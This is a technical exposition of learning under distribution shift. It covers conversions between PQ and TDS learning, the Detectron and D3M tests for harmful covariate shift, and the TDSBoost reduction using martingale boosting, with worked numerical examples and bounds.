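The converted learner can also accept test sets with a slight shift, which the TDS definition does not require. If the total variation distance between P and Q is θ, the selector abstains on at most ε/4 + θ of the test distribution. If this share is measured to within ε/8 instead of ε/4, the measured value stays below the threshold of ε/2 as long as θ is at most ε/8. For ε = 0.1, this allows a distance of up to 0.0125 and requires about 11,800 fresh points by Hoeffding's inequality.

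With noisy labels the conversion loses accuracy, because it adds the PQ learner's rejection rate to its error. Goel and colleagues give a PQ learner with error of order λ/η at rejection rate η, where λ is the joint optimal error. The sum of λ/η and η is smallest at η = √λ, where it equals 2√λ. A TDS learner built directly can reach an error of order λ, so Goel and colleagues do not use the conversion in the noisy case.

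With the constants proven so far, the direct approach gives a better error bound than the conversion only when λ is small. The direct learner of Klivans and colleagues, which uses moment matching, has an error of at most 32λ + ε. The PQ guarantee in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* has no hidden constant, so its converted bound can be compared with this one. If one function is best on both distributions and errs equally often on each, then, ignoring ε, the converted bound for λ = 0.1 per cent is about 6.4 per cent and the direct bound is 3.2 per cent. For λ = 1 per cent, the converted bound is 20.5 per cent and the direct bound is 32 per cent.

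### Detectron, a practical test based on disagreement

Hospitals and companies often want to know whether they can still trust a classifier they already use on new data. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, built a test for this, Detectron, by adapting Rejectron to neural networks and decision trees. Like the conversion, Detectron counts suspicious test points and uses the count to reach a verdict on the whole set.

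Detectron starts from the deployed classifier h, its labelled training data and a small unlabelled test set. It trains a second classifier of the same type to fit the training labels but disagree with h on the test points. Each of the N test points has a weight of 1/(N + 1), so disagreeing on all of them counts for less than getting one more training label right. Rejectron does this by repeating the training points, which is impractical for large data sets. Detectron then sets aside the test points on which the two classifiers disagree and trains another classifier in the same way with the remaining ones, up to a total of five. The disagreement rate is the share of test points on which at least one of these classifiers differs from h.

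A fixed threshold, as in the conversion, would not work for this rate, because a neural network that trains for long enough can learn to disagree with h on any small set of points, whether or not there is a shift. In one experiment with 100 images, the gap between the disagreement rates on shifted and unshifted images was widest after about 50 training batches, then shrank as both rates approached 100 per cent. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore calibrate the test by running the same procedure on 100 random samples of held-out data from the training distribution, each as large as the test set. Detectron reports a shift if the rate on the test set exceeds the 95th percentile of the calibration rates, so when there is no shift, it reports one about 5 per cent of the time.

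Calibration also allows training and measurement on the same test points, because reusing them inflates the disagreement rate and the calibration rates in the same way. Splitting a test set of ten would leave too few points to train on or to measure with.

The accompanying theorem covers a simpler version that measures disagreement on n fresh points from each distribution. If P = Q, the two counts follow the same distribution, so by symmetry the count from Q is larger with probability below one half. Allowing for ties, the limit is about 0.41 for n = 10. If the count from Q is larger more often than that, P and Q must differ, but this does not prove that h performs badly on the shifted data.

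In TDS learning terms, Detectron has completeness but no soundness guarantee. If it reports no shift, there is no guaranteed bound on the error of h on the test set. Because it doesn't guarantee soundness, it can work with 10 to 50 test points, while the conversion needs hundreds or thousands.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three shifts. CIFAR-10.1 is a re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 image set with subtle differences. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and the UCI heart disease data come from patients in several countries. The table shows how often each method detected the shift in 100 random test sets, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 5 per cent. The entropy version of Detectron measures the uncertainty of the averaged predictions of all the classifiers instead of the disagreement rate. The last column shows the best result from seven comparison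 methods for each row.

| Data set | Test points | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 37% | 35% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 20 | 54% | 56% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 97% | 97% | 42% |
| Camelyon17 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| UCI heart disease | 10 | 24% | 45% | 15% |
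| UCI heart disease | 20 | 57% | 88% | 51% |
| UCI heart disease | 50 | 82% | 100% | 98% |

The advantage is large on Camelyon17 with few test points, and the entropy version also has a large advantage on the heart disease data. On CIFAR-10.1 with 10 or 20 images, the advantage is smaller than the standard error of about 5 percentage points. The plain disagreement rate, which is closest to the PQ selector, does worse than the best comparison method on the heart disease data with 50 patients.

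The disagreements also contain information about single points. On CIFAR-10.1, accuracy on the images where all classifiers agreed rose as more classifiers were added to the ensemble. The images that Detectron set aside early were therefore mostly ones that h would have misclassified. A verdict on the whole set discards this information and affects everyone in the set. Ginsberg and colleagues give the example of a model that the test clears for hospitals B and C but not for D, whose patients may then receive worse care.

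### Shifts that do no harm

All three shifts in these experiments substantially reduced the accuracy of the original classifiers. The results therefore show how well Detectron detects harmful shifts, but not how often it flags harmless ones. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes how these false alarms happen. The test data move to a region where h is still correct, but some other classifier fits the training data equally well and labels the new region differently. Detectron finds that classifier and reports a shift.

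A PQ learner would have good reason to abstain in the same situation, since either classifier could be the true rule. The alarm is false only because the model class includes rules that cannot be true in the real problem. A smaller class carries the opposite risk. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that Detectron may miss harmful shifts if the class is too simple, since it may contain no function that disagrees with h where h is wrong.

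Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tried to reduce false alarms with a method called D3M. (Krishnan is an author of both papers.) The last layer of the deployed network represents a probability distribution over possible outputs, and D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions from it instead of training new classifiers during use. It records the largest share of test points on which any of these sets differs from the network's usual predictions, and raises an alarm if this share is high compared with the shares for samples from the training distribution. D3M therefore doesn't need access to the training data during use, which matters when the data are patient records.

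Nguyen and colleagues report few false alarms under harmless shifts, and detection rates competitive with standard methods on the three data sets above and on a large set of hospital records. The drawback is that D3M samples alternatives instead of searching for the one that disagrees most. Because only the last layer varies, the samples mostly agree with the network, and D3M has to add randomness to make them differ. The proof that D3M detects harmful shifts depends on assumptions about the shift and the true labels, whereas Rejectron, which searches the whole class, needs no assumption about the shift.

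## From a rejected test set to a test on single points

Turning a TDS learner into a PQ learner is harder, because a TDS learner only accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. The reduction that Klivans and colleagues published in 2026 uses that decision to get information about single points. It runs the TDS learner on the training data and the test points. If the learner accepts, its classifier h has test error at most ε. Then h and a selector that accepts every point satisfy the PQ definition, with a rejection rate of zero.

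A single acceptance is not enough evidence that h is accurate. Suppose the TDS learner may accept and return an inaccurate h in up to 1 per cent of runs. If it accepts a test distribution in only 1 per cent of runs, h may be inaccurate in every accepting run. If it accepts in more than 98 per cent of runs, h is inaccurate in at most 0.01/0.98, or about 1 per cent, of the accepting runs. The reduction therefore depends on how often the learner rejects, which one can estimate by running it repeatedly. Klivans and colleagues call a learner "rejecting" on a given P and Q if it rejects with probability at least 0.02.

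If the learner is rejecting, it responds differently to m test points than to m fresh points from the training distribution. This does not show which test points caused the rejection, and perhaps no single point did. Let P be uniform on [0, 1], and let the density of Q rise evenly from 0.7 at 0 to 1.3 at 1, so that its mean is 0.55 instead of 0.50. Suppose the learner receives 1,000 test points and rejects if their average exceeds 0.525. It rejects about 99.7 per cent of test sets from Q and about 0.3 per cent of those from P. Yet every test point lies where training points are common. Even a point at 0.9, which is slightly more likely under Q, would be unremarkable in a sample from P.

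The output of a test on single points is therefore only a guess at whether a point came from the training distribution P or the test distribution Q. The test's distinguishing advantage is the difference between its probability of outputting "training" on a point from P and on a point from Q. Klivans and colleagues' Algorithm 1 uses any rejecting TDS learner to build such a test, with an advantage of order 1/m.

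### Fixing one training set

The learner accepts a test set of m points from P with probability at least 0.99, by completeness. In the rejecting case, it accepts a test set of m points from Q with probability at most 0.98. The algorithm starts from this gap of at least 0.01, which is an average over random training sets, so many training sets may have no gap.

The algorithm looks for one labelled training set that has a gap by itself. Such sets cannot be too rare, by the reverse Markov inequality: if a quantity never exceeds 1 and its average is at least μ, then it is at least μ/2 with probability at least μ/2, because otherwise its average would be below μ/2 + μ/2 = μ. For example, if the average gap is at least 0.01, at least one training set in 200 has a gap of 0.005 or more.

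For each training set it draws, the algorithm runs the learner on many test sets from P and many from Q and compares the acceptance rates. It keeps the first training set with a measured gap of at least 0.004. If the measured gaps are accurate to within 0.001, a training set with a true gap of 0.005 passes, and any set that passes has a true gap of at least 0.003. In the worst case, the algorithm has to try about 920 training sets to find a suitable one with probability above 99 per cent. If the learner almost always rejects test sets from Q, the first training set is usually suitable.

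### Replacing one point at a time

With the training set fixed, only the m unlabelled points vary. The next step is a hybrid argument, a standard method in cryptography, which replaces m points from P one by one with points from Q. The total change in acceptance probability is the sum of the changes from each replacement, so at least one replacement accounts for at least 1/m of the total.

Take m = 3 and suppose that the learner accepts with the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

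| Source of the three points | Acceptance probability | Drop from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| P, P, P | 0.99 | – |
| Q, P, P | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Q, Q, P | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Q, Q, Q | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The drops add up to 0.59, so the largest must be at least 0.59/3, or about 0.197. Here it is 0.25, at the second position. We can use this drop to test whether an unknown point x came from P or Q. We put x in the second position, a point from Q in the first and a point from P in the third, then run the learner. If it accepts, we guess P, and otherwise Q. The learner accepts with probability 0.80 if x came from P and 0.55 if x came from Q, so the advantage is 0.25. If both sources are equally likely, the guess is right with probability (0.80 + 0.45)/2 = 62.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

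The definition of TDS learning does not cover the two middle rows, because the points in those test sets do not all come from one distribution. The learner may behave erratically on these rows, and its acceptance probability may even rise at some replacement. The net drop must be 0.59, so a rise at one replacement means larger drops at others.

For general m, the total drop is at least 0.003, so some position has a drop of at least 0.003/m. Klivans and colleagues use the slightly weaker bound 1/(500m). The position with this drop is unknown, so the algorithm tries every position.

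### Freezing the other points

The test still needs m − 1 points besides x. The drop at the right position is an average over random choices of these points, but the algorithm must fix one choice. By the reverse Markov inequality, a random choice has an advantage of at least 1/(1,000m) with probability at least 1/(1,000m). The algorithm therefore draws many sets of m − 1 points for each position, measures the advantage of each resulting test on fresh points from P and Q, and returns the first test with a measured advantage of at least 1/(2,000m).

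The earlier example with averages shows why most choices of companions are useless. The learner accepts if the 1,000 points add up to at most 525. Suppose about half of the 999 companions come from each distribution. If the companions add up to at most 524, the learner accepts for every x, and if they add up to more than 525, it rejects for every x. The verdict depends on x only when their sum is between 524 and 525, which happens for about 4.4 per cent of choices of companions. If the sum is 524.5, the learner accepts exactly those x that are at most 0.5. This test has an advantage of 0.075, the most any test on a single point can achieve for this P and Q.

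The general guarantee is much smaller. The next table follows the gap through the proof.

| Stage | Guaranteed gap | For m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| m points, random training set | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| m points, fixed training set | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| One point, random companions | 1/(500m) | 0.000002 |
| One point, suitable frozen companions | 1/(1,000m) | 0.000001 |
| Test that the search returns | 0.49/(1,000m) | 0.00000049 |

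The last row is slightly less than half the previous row because the search accepts a measured advantage of 1/(2,000m) and the measurement may be off by 1/(100,000m).

A simpler test would pick a position at random and draw a new training set and new companions for every x. It would have an advantage of at least 0.01/m without any search. But it would need new labelled and unlabelled data for each point, while a selector must work on any number of points after training ends. The test from Algorithm 1 needs no further data at that stage. Fixing the training set first also requires fewer labelled examples, since the longer search for companions uses only unlabelled points.

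### Counting samples and calls

The first stage makes on the order of log²(1/δ) calls to the learner, where δ is the permitted failure probability. The number of calls does not depend on m, but each call uses m unlabelled points. The number of labelled training sets is of order log(1/δ).

The second stage needs many more calls and samples. It uses on the order of m sets of companions for each of m positions. Measuring an advantage of order 1/m takes on the order of m² points from each distribution, with one call per point, so the total is on the order of m⁴ calls, up to logarithmic factors. The number of samples is also of order m⁴, because the algorithm draws new points for every measurement. It could reuse the same measurement points for all candidate tests, since the sample is already large enough for all the estimates to be accurate at once. Most of the samples would then be companions,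 which number on the order of m³.

These figures are polynomial but far from practical. For m = 1,000, m⁴ is a trillion, and with the constants in the proof, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 4 × 10²⁵ calls in the worst case, before logarithmic factors. The number is so large mainly because each advantage is measured to within 1/(100,000m). An accuracy of 1/(4,000m) would reduce the number of calls by a factor of 625 but roughly halve the guaranteed advantage. Klivans and colleagues do not try to optimise the constants, since a polynomial bound is enough for the equivalence.

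### How weak the resulting test is

If a point is equally likely to come from P or Q, a test with advantage γ identifies its source with probability (1 + γ)/2. For m = 1,000, Algorithm 1 therefore guarantees a success rate of about 50.00002 per cent. Most of this weakness comes from dividing by m, not from the small constants. Even if the learner always accepted samples from P and always rejected samples from Q, the average drop per replacement would be only 0.001, giving a success rate of 50.05 per cent.

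A better proof could improve the constants, but not the dependence on m. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) gives essentially this example. Let Q produce a point of a kind never seen in training with probability 1/m, and otherwise a point from P. A test set of m points from Q contains at least one new point with probability above 63 per cent, so a learner that rejects whenever it sees one rejects Q's test sets with that probability and never rejects P's. But a single test point is new with probability only 1/m, so no test on one point has an advantage above 1/m, however long it runs or however often it is repeated on that point.

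The loss is smaller when the shift affects all points a little, as in the example with averages. Kontorovich compares two coins that land heads with probabilities slightly above and slightly below one half, and shows that the total variation distance between m tosses of each is at most √m times the distance between single tosses. So if a learner can separate m tosses of one coin from m tosses of the other with a constant gap, a single toss separates the coins with an advantage of at least order 1/√m. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* that these two cases are the extremes. As long as the distance between m-point samples is not close to 1, it is at least √m times and at most m times the distance between single points, up to constant factors.

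Cryptographers face a similar loss when they turn a test that recognises a pseudorandom string of k bits into a predictor for a single bit, because the advantage falls by a factor of k. Fefferman, Shaltiel and colleagues (2013), in *On Beating the Hybrid Argument*, avoid this loss in certain natural settings. Kontorovich's example rules out a general improvement of this kind for tests on single points.

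### Learning by refutation

Earlier work used the same argument to turn algorithms that detect random labels into learners. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) traces the idea to Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton (1993), who showed that an algorithm that breaks a cryptographic pseudorandom generator yields a learner that succeeds on most randomly chosen target functions.

Vadhan (2017), in *On Learning versus Refutation*, extended the connection to PAC learning, where the learner must succeed for every function in the class. He starts with a refuter, an algorithm that receives n labelled points and tests whether their labels are random. It outputs "random" with probability at most 1/3 if some function in the class fits all the labels, and with probability at least 2/3 if the labels are independent coin tosses.

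To predict the label of a new point x, Vadhan's learner places x at a random position among n points. The points before x keep their true labels, while x and all later points receive random ones. The learner then runs the refuter. If the refuter outputs "random", the learner predicts the opposite of the label it gave x, and otherwise it predicts that label. The hybrid argument here replaces labels instead of points and spreads the gap of 1/3 over n replacements, so the prediction is right with probability at least (1 + 1/(3n))/2, or about 50.017 per cent for n = 1,000. Boosting then combines many such weak predictors into an accurate one.

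Kothari and Livni (2017), in *Agnostic Learning by Refuting*, independently proved a similar result for noisy labels. Their refuter separates random labels from labels that merely correlate with some function in the class. For each position, they run the refuter with x labelled +1 and again with x labelled −1, and use the difference between the two answers as a prediction. They then use fresh labelled data to choose the position that gives the best predictor. If the class fits the labels well enough for the refuter to detect it, this predictor's correlation with the true labels is at least 2/(3m), where m is the number of points.

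The opposite direction, building a refuter from a learner, is easy, as it is with PQ and TDS learning. Kothari and Livni train the learner on half of the labelled points and check its predictions on the other half. If the labels are random, the predictions will do no better than chance. The check requires fresh points for the same reason that the conversion from PQ to TDS learning requires a second batch.

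In the work on refutation, the hybrid argument produces a label predictor. Applied to a TDS learner, it instead produces a guess about whether a point came from the training or test distribution. A selector needs this guess because it should abstain on points that are typical of the test distribution and rare in training. Boosting the guess is harder than boosting a label predictor. Standard boosting methods rerun the weak learner on reweighted data, where Vadhan's refuter must still distinguish genuine labels from random ones. A TDS learner may instead accept the reweighted test data and return a classifier, so the booster gets no new test. That classifier is accurate on the reweighted distribution but may be inaccurate on Q.

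The training distribution also matters at this stage. Kothari and Livni use a form of boosting that changes only the labels, so a refuter for one distribution of points yields a learner for that distribution. Vadhan's boosting changes the distribution of the points, so his refuter must work for every distribution. Algorithm 1 always runs the TDS learner on training data from P, so a learner designed only for Gaussian training data can still supply a weak test if P is Gaussian. The reduction needs a learner for other training distributions only when it combines weak tests.

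## From a weak single-point test to a full selector

The weak test from Algorithm 1 is only slightly better than a coin toss at telling whether a point came from the training distribution P or the test distribution Q. Boosting is the standard way to turn such a test into a reliable one. It runs a weak learner repeatedly on altered versions of the data and combines the different weak classifiers that result. After each round, AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, gives more weight to the points that the latest classifier got wrong, and the next classifier has to do better than chance on the reweighted data. After enough rounds, a weighted vote of all the classifiers is right on almost all points.

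### Why AdaBoost fails here

In this problem, the two classes are "training" and "test". AdaBoost would reweight the points from both sources, giving new distributions P′ and Q′, and run the TDS learner on them. If the learner accepts, AdaBoost gets no new weak test, only a classifier with error at most ε on Q′. As Klivans and colleagues point out, this classifier may be much less accurate on Q. Suppose the earlier tests easily recognised the test points in some region A, so AdaBoost has reduced the weight of A from 40 per cent of Q to 1 per cent of Q′. With ε = 0.02, the classifier may mislabel every point in A, which is an error of 40 per cent on Q.

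Dividing the domain into regions avoids the problem. If the regions R₁, …, R_k do not overlap and together cover the domain, then

Q(h ≠ f) = Σ Q(R_i) · Q(h ≠ f | R_i),

so the error on Q is a weighted average of the errors within the regions. If the TDS learner accepts the data from one region, its classifier can label that region, whatever happens elsewhere. Klivans and colleagues therefore look for a division in which every region has one of two properties: the learner accepts there, or one of the two distributions is almost absent. They can always make progress towards one, because a learner that often rejects the data from a region supplies a weak test for dividing that region further. If P and Q are identical within a region, the learner must accept by completeness.

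### Martingale boosting

*Martingale Boosting* (Long and Servedio, 2005) introduced an algorithm that divides the domain in this way, with the aim of building a simple booster that tolerates mislabelled training data. The algorithm arranges nodes in a triangular grid with T levels, where level t has t nodes. Every point starts at the node on the first level. Each node has its own weak classifier, which sends the point to one of two neighbouring nodes on the next level. For the present problem, "training" sends it right and "test" sends it left. The booster outputs "training" if the point ends in the right half of the grid and "test" if it ends in the left half.

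Routes with the same number of right turns meet at the same node, so the grid has only T(T + 1)/2 nodes. Without this merging, the width would double at every level.

In the full version of *Martingale Boosting*, Long and Servedio (2008) compare their method with Boost-by-Majority, an older algorithm that uses the same grid but only one weak classifier per level. Boost-by-Majority trains that classifier on all the points at once, weighted by their positions, so it would fail here for the same reason as AdaBoost. In martingale boosting, each classifier learns only from the points that reach its node, so the algorithm can stop at one node and continue at the others.

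A weak test can be better than chance overall and still send most points from both sources the same way. Suppose it outputs "training" for 90 per cent of points from P and 80 per cent of points from Q. Nearly all points would then drift to the right. Long and Servedio correct this with a biased coin. If half of the points come from each source, the more common output, "training", has a frequency of r = 0.85. The balanced test keeps each "training" output with probability 1/(2r), or about 59 per cent, and otherwise changes it to "test". It doesn't change outputs that were already "test". Points from P now go right with probability 52.9 per cent and points from Q with probability 47.1 per cent. This shrinks the difference from 10 to 5.9 percentage points, but the two groups now drift in opposite directions. Balancing never reduces the difference by more than half.

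(The formula printed in the balancing routine of Klivans and colleagues appears to contain a slip. It would unbalance a test that is already balanced, so the calculations here use the rule of Long and Servedio.)

The drift ensures that most points end in the correct half. Let γ be half the distinguishing advantage of the weak tests, so that each is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ when both sources are equally likely. After balancing, a point from P goes right with probability at least 1/2 + γ/2 at every node. After T steps it is on average at least γT/2 positions to the right of the middle. The steps are not independent, because the node a point has reached determines the next test. But the bias holds at every node, whatever route led there. Mathematicians call the resulting process a submartingale, and Azuma's inequality limits how far it can fall behind its average drift:

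probability that a point from P ends in the left half ≤ exp(−γ²T/8).

By symmetry, the same bound holds for points from Q that end in the right half. With T = 8 ln(2/ε)/γ² levels, both probabilities are at most ε/2.

### What TDSBoost does at each node

Klivans and colleagues' algorithm, TDSBoost, builds the grid from the top down and treats each node N as a new TDS learning problem. Let P(N) and Q(N) be the probabilities that a point drawn from P and Q, respectively, reaches N.

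1. Estimate P(N) and Q(N). If either estimate is below 3ε/(4T(T + 1)), make N a leaf, which is a node where points stop.
2. Otherwise, draw points from P and Q, keep those that reach N, and run the TDS learner on these alone. Repeat this to measure how often it accepts. If it accepts in at least 95 per cent of runs, make N a leaf and store a classifier for it.
3. If the learner accepts less often, use Algorithm 1 to find a weak test for the points that reach N. Balance the test and use it to send points on to the next level.

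On the last level there is nowhere to send points, so the algorithm skips the first and third steps and every node is a leaf.

The training points that reach N are still labelled by f, so they are valid input for a distribution-free TDS learner. The 95 per cent threshold also guarantees that Algorithm 1 works when the third step calls it. The measured acceptance rate is accurate to within one percentage point, so a measured rate below 95 per cent means a true rate below 96 per cent. The learner then rejects in more than 4 per cent of runs, which is above the 2 per cent that Algorithm 1 needs.

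To evaluate the final selector and classifier on a point, the user sends the point through the grid until it reaches a leaf, which determines both outputs.

| Reason for the leaf | Selector | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no points from P arrive | Abstains | Not used |
| Almost no points from Q arrive | Labels | Always +1 |
| Last level, left half | Abstains | Not used |
| Last level, right half | Labels | Always +1 |
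| The TDS learner accepts, on any level | Labels | Majority vote of the learner's classifiers |

The classifier gives the label +1 without any evidence in the second and fourth rows. The definition of PQ learning allows this because very few test points end in these leaves. Many training points may end there, though, and the classifier may mislabel them. The definition allows this too, since, as described earlier, it limits errors on Q but not on P. A sensible implementation would use a classifier that is accurate on P in these leaves. The TDS learner can provide one, since it must accept and return an accurate classifier when its unlabelled points also come from P.

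### A test set with 10 per cent new scans

In the hospital example, the hospital sends 90 familiar scans for every 10 that show a new disease. Suppose the TDS learner rejects whenever some of its test points are new scans, and Algorithm 1 finds an unusually good test, which outputs "test" for every new scan and "training" for every familiar one, whichever source it came from.

At the first node, the test outputs "training" for all points from P and 90 per cent of points from Q, an average of 95 per cent. The balanced version keeps this output with probability 1/1.9, so a familiar scan goes to the right-hand node with probability 52.6 per cent, while every new scan goes to the left. The right-hand node therefore contains only familiar scans, and those from P and Q have the same distribution. The learner has to accept, so the node becomes a leaf with an accurate classifier.

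At the left-hand node, new scans make up 19 per cent of the test points, up from 10 per cent, and the algorithm repeats the procedure there. The table shows the leftmost node at each level.

| Splits so far | Share of P that reaches the leftmost node | New scans among its test points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 47.4% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 21.2% | 34.4% |
| 3 | 8.4% | 57.0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 81.5% |
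| 5 | 0.40% | 96.6% |
| 6 | 0.013% | 99.9% |

After a few more splits, almost no training points reach the leftmost node, so it becomes a leaf where the selector abstains. The final selector abstains on every new scan and labels almost every familiar one, even though the TDS learner would have rejected the whole test set. With the much weaker tests that Algorithm 1 guarantees, the same separation takes very many levels.

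### How a majority vote makes acceptance dependable

A single accepting run is not reliable enough for a leaf. If the learner fails with probability at most 1 per cent and accepts in at least 94 per cent of runs, up to about 1.1 per cent of the accepting runs return an inaccurate classifier. That risk is small for one leaf, but the grid may have many leaves, and without test labels the algorithm can't tell which classifiers are accurate.

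TDSBoost therefore runs the learner repeatedly on fresh data and labels each point by a majority vote of the classifiers from accepting runs. Suppose at most a third of these classifiers are inaccurate. In the worst case, exactly a third are, and they are wrong on every point. The vote is then wrong on a point only if at least another sixth of all the classifiers, which is a quarter of the accurate ones, also err on it. Each accurate classifier errs on at most a fraction ε of the test points at the leaf, so the vote errs on at most a fraction 4ε of those points, which is the error bound that Klivans and colleagues use.

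With 20 accepting runs, the probability that more than a third return inaccurate classifiers is about one in a billion. A grid with trillions of nodes needs a smaller failure probability, but the required number of runs grows only with the logarithm of T/(εδ), where δ is the allowed failure probability of the whole procedure.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 7 of Klivans and colleagues shows that TDSBoost turns a distribution-free TDS learner for a class C into a PQ learner for C. If the TDS learner uses m training and test points in total, has error at most ε when it accepts, and fails with probability at most 0.01, then the PQ learner has error and rejection rate both of order ε and fails with probability δ. The number of calls to the TDS learner and the number of additional samples are polynomial in m, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

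The algorithm sets its parameters so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all estimates are accurate, all weak tests have their guaranteed advantage and all majority votes meet the 4ε bound. Assuming these conditions hold, we only need to add up the contributions of the leaves.

The selector abstains on a point from P in two cases.

- The point reaches a leaf where P is almost absent. The estimate of P(N) at such a leaf is below 3ε/(4T(T + 1)) and may be off by ε/(4T(T + 1)), so P(N) is at most ε/(T(T + 1)). The grid has T(T + 1)/2 nodes, so these leaves together contribute at most ε/2.
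- The point ends in the left half of the last level. By the random-walk bound, this has probability at most ε/2 if T is large enough.

The rejection rate is therefore at most ε.

A test point that the selector accepts can receive a wrong label in three cases.

- It reaches a leaf where Q is almost absent. These leaves contribute at most ε/2, by the same calculation as for P.
- It ends in the right half of the last level, which has probability at most ε/2.
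- It reaches a leaf where the TDS learner accepts. The classifier there errs on at most a fraction 4ε of the test points that arrive, so these leaves contribute at most Σ Q(N) · 4ε ≤ 4ε.

The error is therefore at most 5ε. Running the TDS learner with ε = 0.01 is enough to get a PQ learner with error and rejection rate of at most 0.05.

The random-walk bound must also cover points that stop at a leaf before the last level. Long and Servedio handle these points by continuing their walks with imaginary coin tosses that have the required bias. The extended walks obey the same bound as before, and points that never stop early account for only some of these walks.

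If P and Q are equal, the TDS learner accepts at the first node and the selector never abstains. Theorem 7 and the simple conversion in the opposite direction together show that distribution-free PQ and TDS learning are equivalent up to polynomial factors.

### What the reduction costs

The number of levels is T = Cm² log(1/ε), where C is a constant that Klivans and colleagues do not specify. The m² factor comes from the random walk. With an advantage of order 1/m, a point drifts on the order of T/m positions in T steps, while chance moves it about √T positions either way. The drift exceeds the chance movement only when T is larger than about m².

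If we set C = 1 to estimate the size roughly, the grid for m = 1,000 and ε = 0.05 has about 3 million levels and 4.5 trillion nodes. Most of these nodes would probably never be needed. If every test has an advantage of about 1/m, nearly all points stay within a few thousand positions of the middle, and the algorithm stops at nodes further out. That still leaves tens of billions of nodes, and finding a weak test for one of them takes on the order of m⁴, or a trillion, calls to the TDS learner.

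The algorithm may also have to draw many points to get data for a node. It continues at nodes reached by as few as about one point in 240 trillion, and at that rate it has to draw 240 trillion points on average to get one it can use.

The constants in the proofs make the number of levels far larger. For 1,000 test points, Algorithm 1 guarantees a distinguishing advantage of only 0.00000049. Long and Servedio's formula then requires about 490 trillion levels for ε = 0.05, so the reduction is impractical even though it is polynomial.

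The algorithm fixes the number of levels in advance, based on the weakest test it may encounter, so it gains little if some tests turn out to be much better. In *Adaptive Martingale Boosting*, Long and Servedio describe this as a drawback of their original method and present a variant that exploits differences in the quality of the weak classifiers. Klivans and colleagues build on the original version.

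Using the finished selector also takes a lot of computation. Each weak test runs the TDS learner on the new point together with the node's frozen training set and companions. Labelling one point may take one run per level, or up to 3 million runs in the example with C = 1. The selector and classifier must also include the stored data for every node and either the TDS learner's code or some other way to call it.

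Both are randomised, because balancing uses coin tosses and the TDS learner may use its own. The same point can take different routes, so the selector may label it one time and abstain on it the next. The bounds on error and rejection hold on average over both the coin tosses and the points.

### Noisy labels and the trade-off between error and rejection

In the agnostic setting, when a TDS learner accepts, its error is at most Aλ + ε, where λ is the joint optimal error and A is a constant. Theorem 32 of Klivans and colleagues converts such a learner into a PQ learner with error of order λ/η + ε and a rejection rate of order η + ε, where the user can choose η freely.

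The algorithm must also turn a node N into a leaf where the selector abstains if P(N) is at most η · Q(N). Otherwise, a small amount of training noise could make the classifier mislabel a large part of the test set. Suppose the best function in the class errs on 1 per cent of training points, and all of these errors fall in a leaf that receives 1 per cent of P but 50 per cent of Q. The training labels there are useless, so the classifier may mislabel half of the test set. With η = 0.1, the selector abstains in this leaf, which contains only 1 per cent of P.

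Now suppose the same leaf receives 9 per cent of Q. Its share of P is then more than a tenth of its share of Q, so the rule does not apply. The classifier may mislabel all the test points there, giving an error of 9 per cent on Q, close to the bound of λ/η = 10 per cent.

The new abstaining leaves add at most η to the rejection rate, because each such leaf N satisfies P(N) ≤ η · Q(N) and the probabilities Q(N) sum to at most 1.

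To bound the error, let f* be the function that achieves λ. Let p(N) and q(N) be its error rates on the training and test points that reach N. If the TDS learner accepts at N, its classifier has error at most A(p(N) + q(N)) + ε on the test points there. Any accepting leaf that the new rule has left in place satisfies Q(N) < P(N)/η. Summing over these leaves gives

Σ Q(N) · [A p(N) + A q(N) + ε]

≤ (A/η) Σ P(N) p(N) + A Σ Q(N) q(N) + ε

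≤ Aλ/η + ε.

In the last step, the first sum is at most the training error of f* and the second is at most its test error. These errors add up to λ, and η is at most 1. The majority vote and the estimates only change the constants, and the other leaves add a term of order ε. The corresponding formula in the preprint by Klivans and colleagues pairs the training weights with the test errors and vice versa. This appears to be a slip in the superscripts and does not affect the theorem.

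For λ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the error and rejection bounds are both about 0.1, up to constants and the ε terms. Lowering η to 0.02 reduces the rejection bound but raises the error bound to 0.5. Raising η to 0.5 lowers the error bound to 0.02, but the selector may abstain on about half of the training distribution.

No algorithm can avoid this trade-off, even with unlimited data and computing time, as a small example shows. Let P be uniform on 100 points, and let Q be uniform on 20 of them. The class consists of the 100 functions that label one point +1 and the rest −1. One of these functions gives the true test labels, and its positive point is equally likely to be any of the 20. The training labels are all −1, so this function errs on 1 per cent of P and none of Q, which gives λ = 0.01. The training data contain no information about which of the 20 points is positive.

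If the learner may reject at most 10 per cent of P, it can abstain on at most 10 of the 20 points. It therefore accepts the positive point with probability at least one half, and labelling that point −1 causes an error of 5 per cent on Q. Guessing which point is positive would raise the average error, because a wrong guess adds another mistake. The average error is thus at least 2.5 per cent, or λ/(4η). Klivans and colleagues state a general lower bound of order λ/η, which they say follows from a small change to an earlier proof by Goldwasser and colleagues.

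That earlier result is the square-root lower bound on the sum of error and rejection, which holds even if the best function makes no errors on the test distribution. For a training error of 1 per cent, it gives √(0.01/8), or about 3.5 per cent. The upper bound is smallest when η = √λ = 0.1, where its two terms sum to about 20 per cent, ignoring constants. Both bounds grow as √λ, so they differ only by a constant factor. That factor still matters in practice, because an application might tolerate a combined error and rejection of 3.5 per cent but not 20 per cent.

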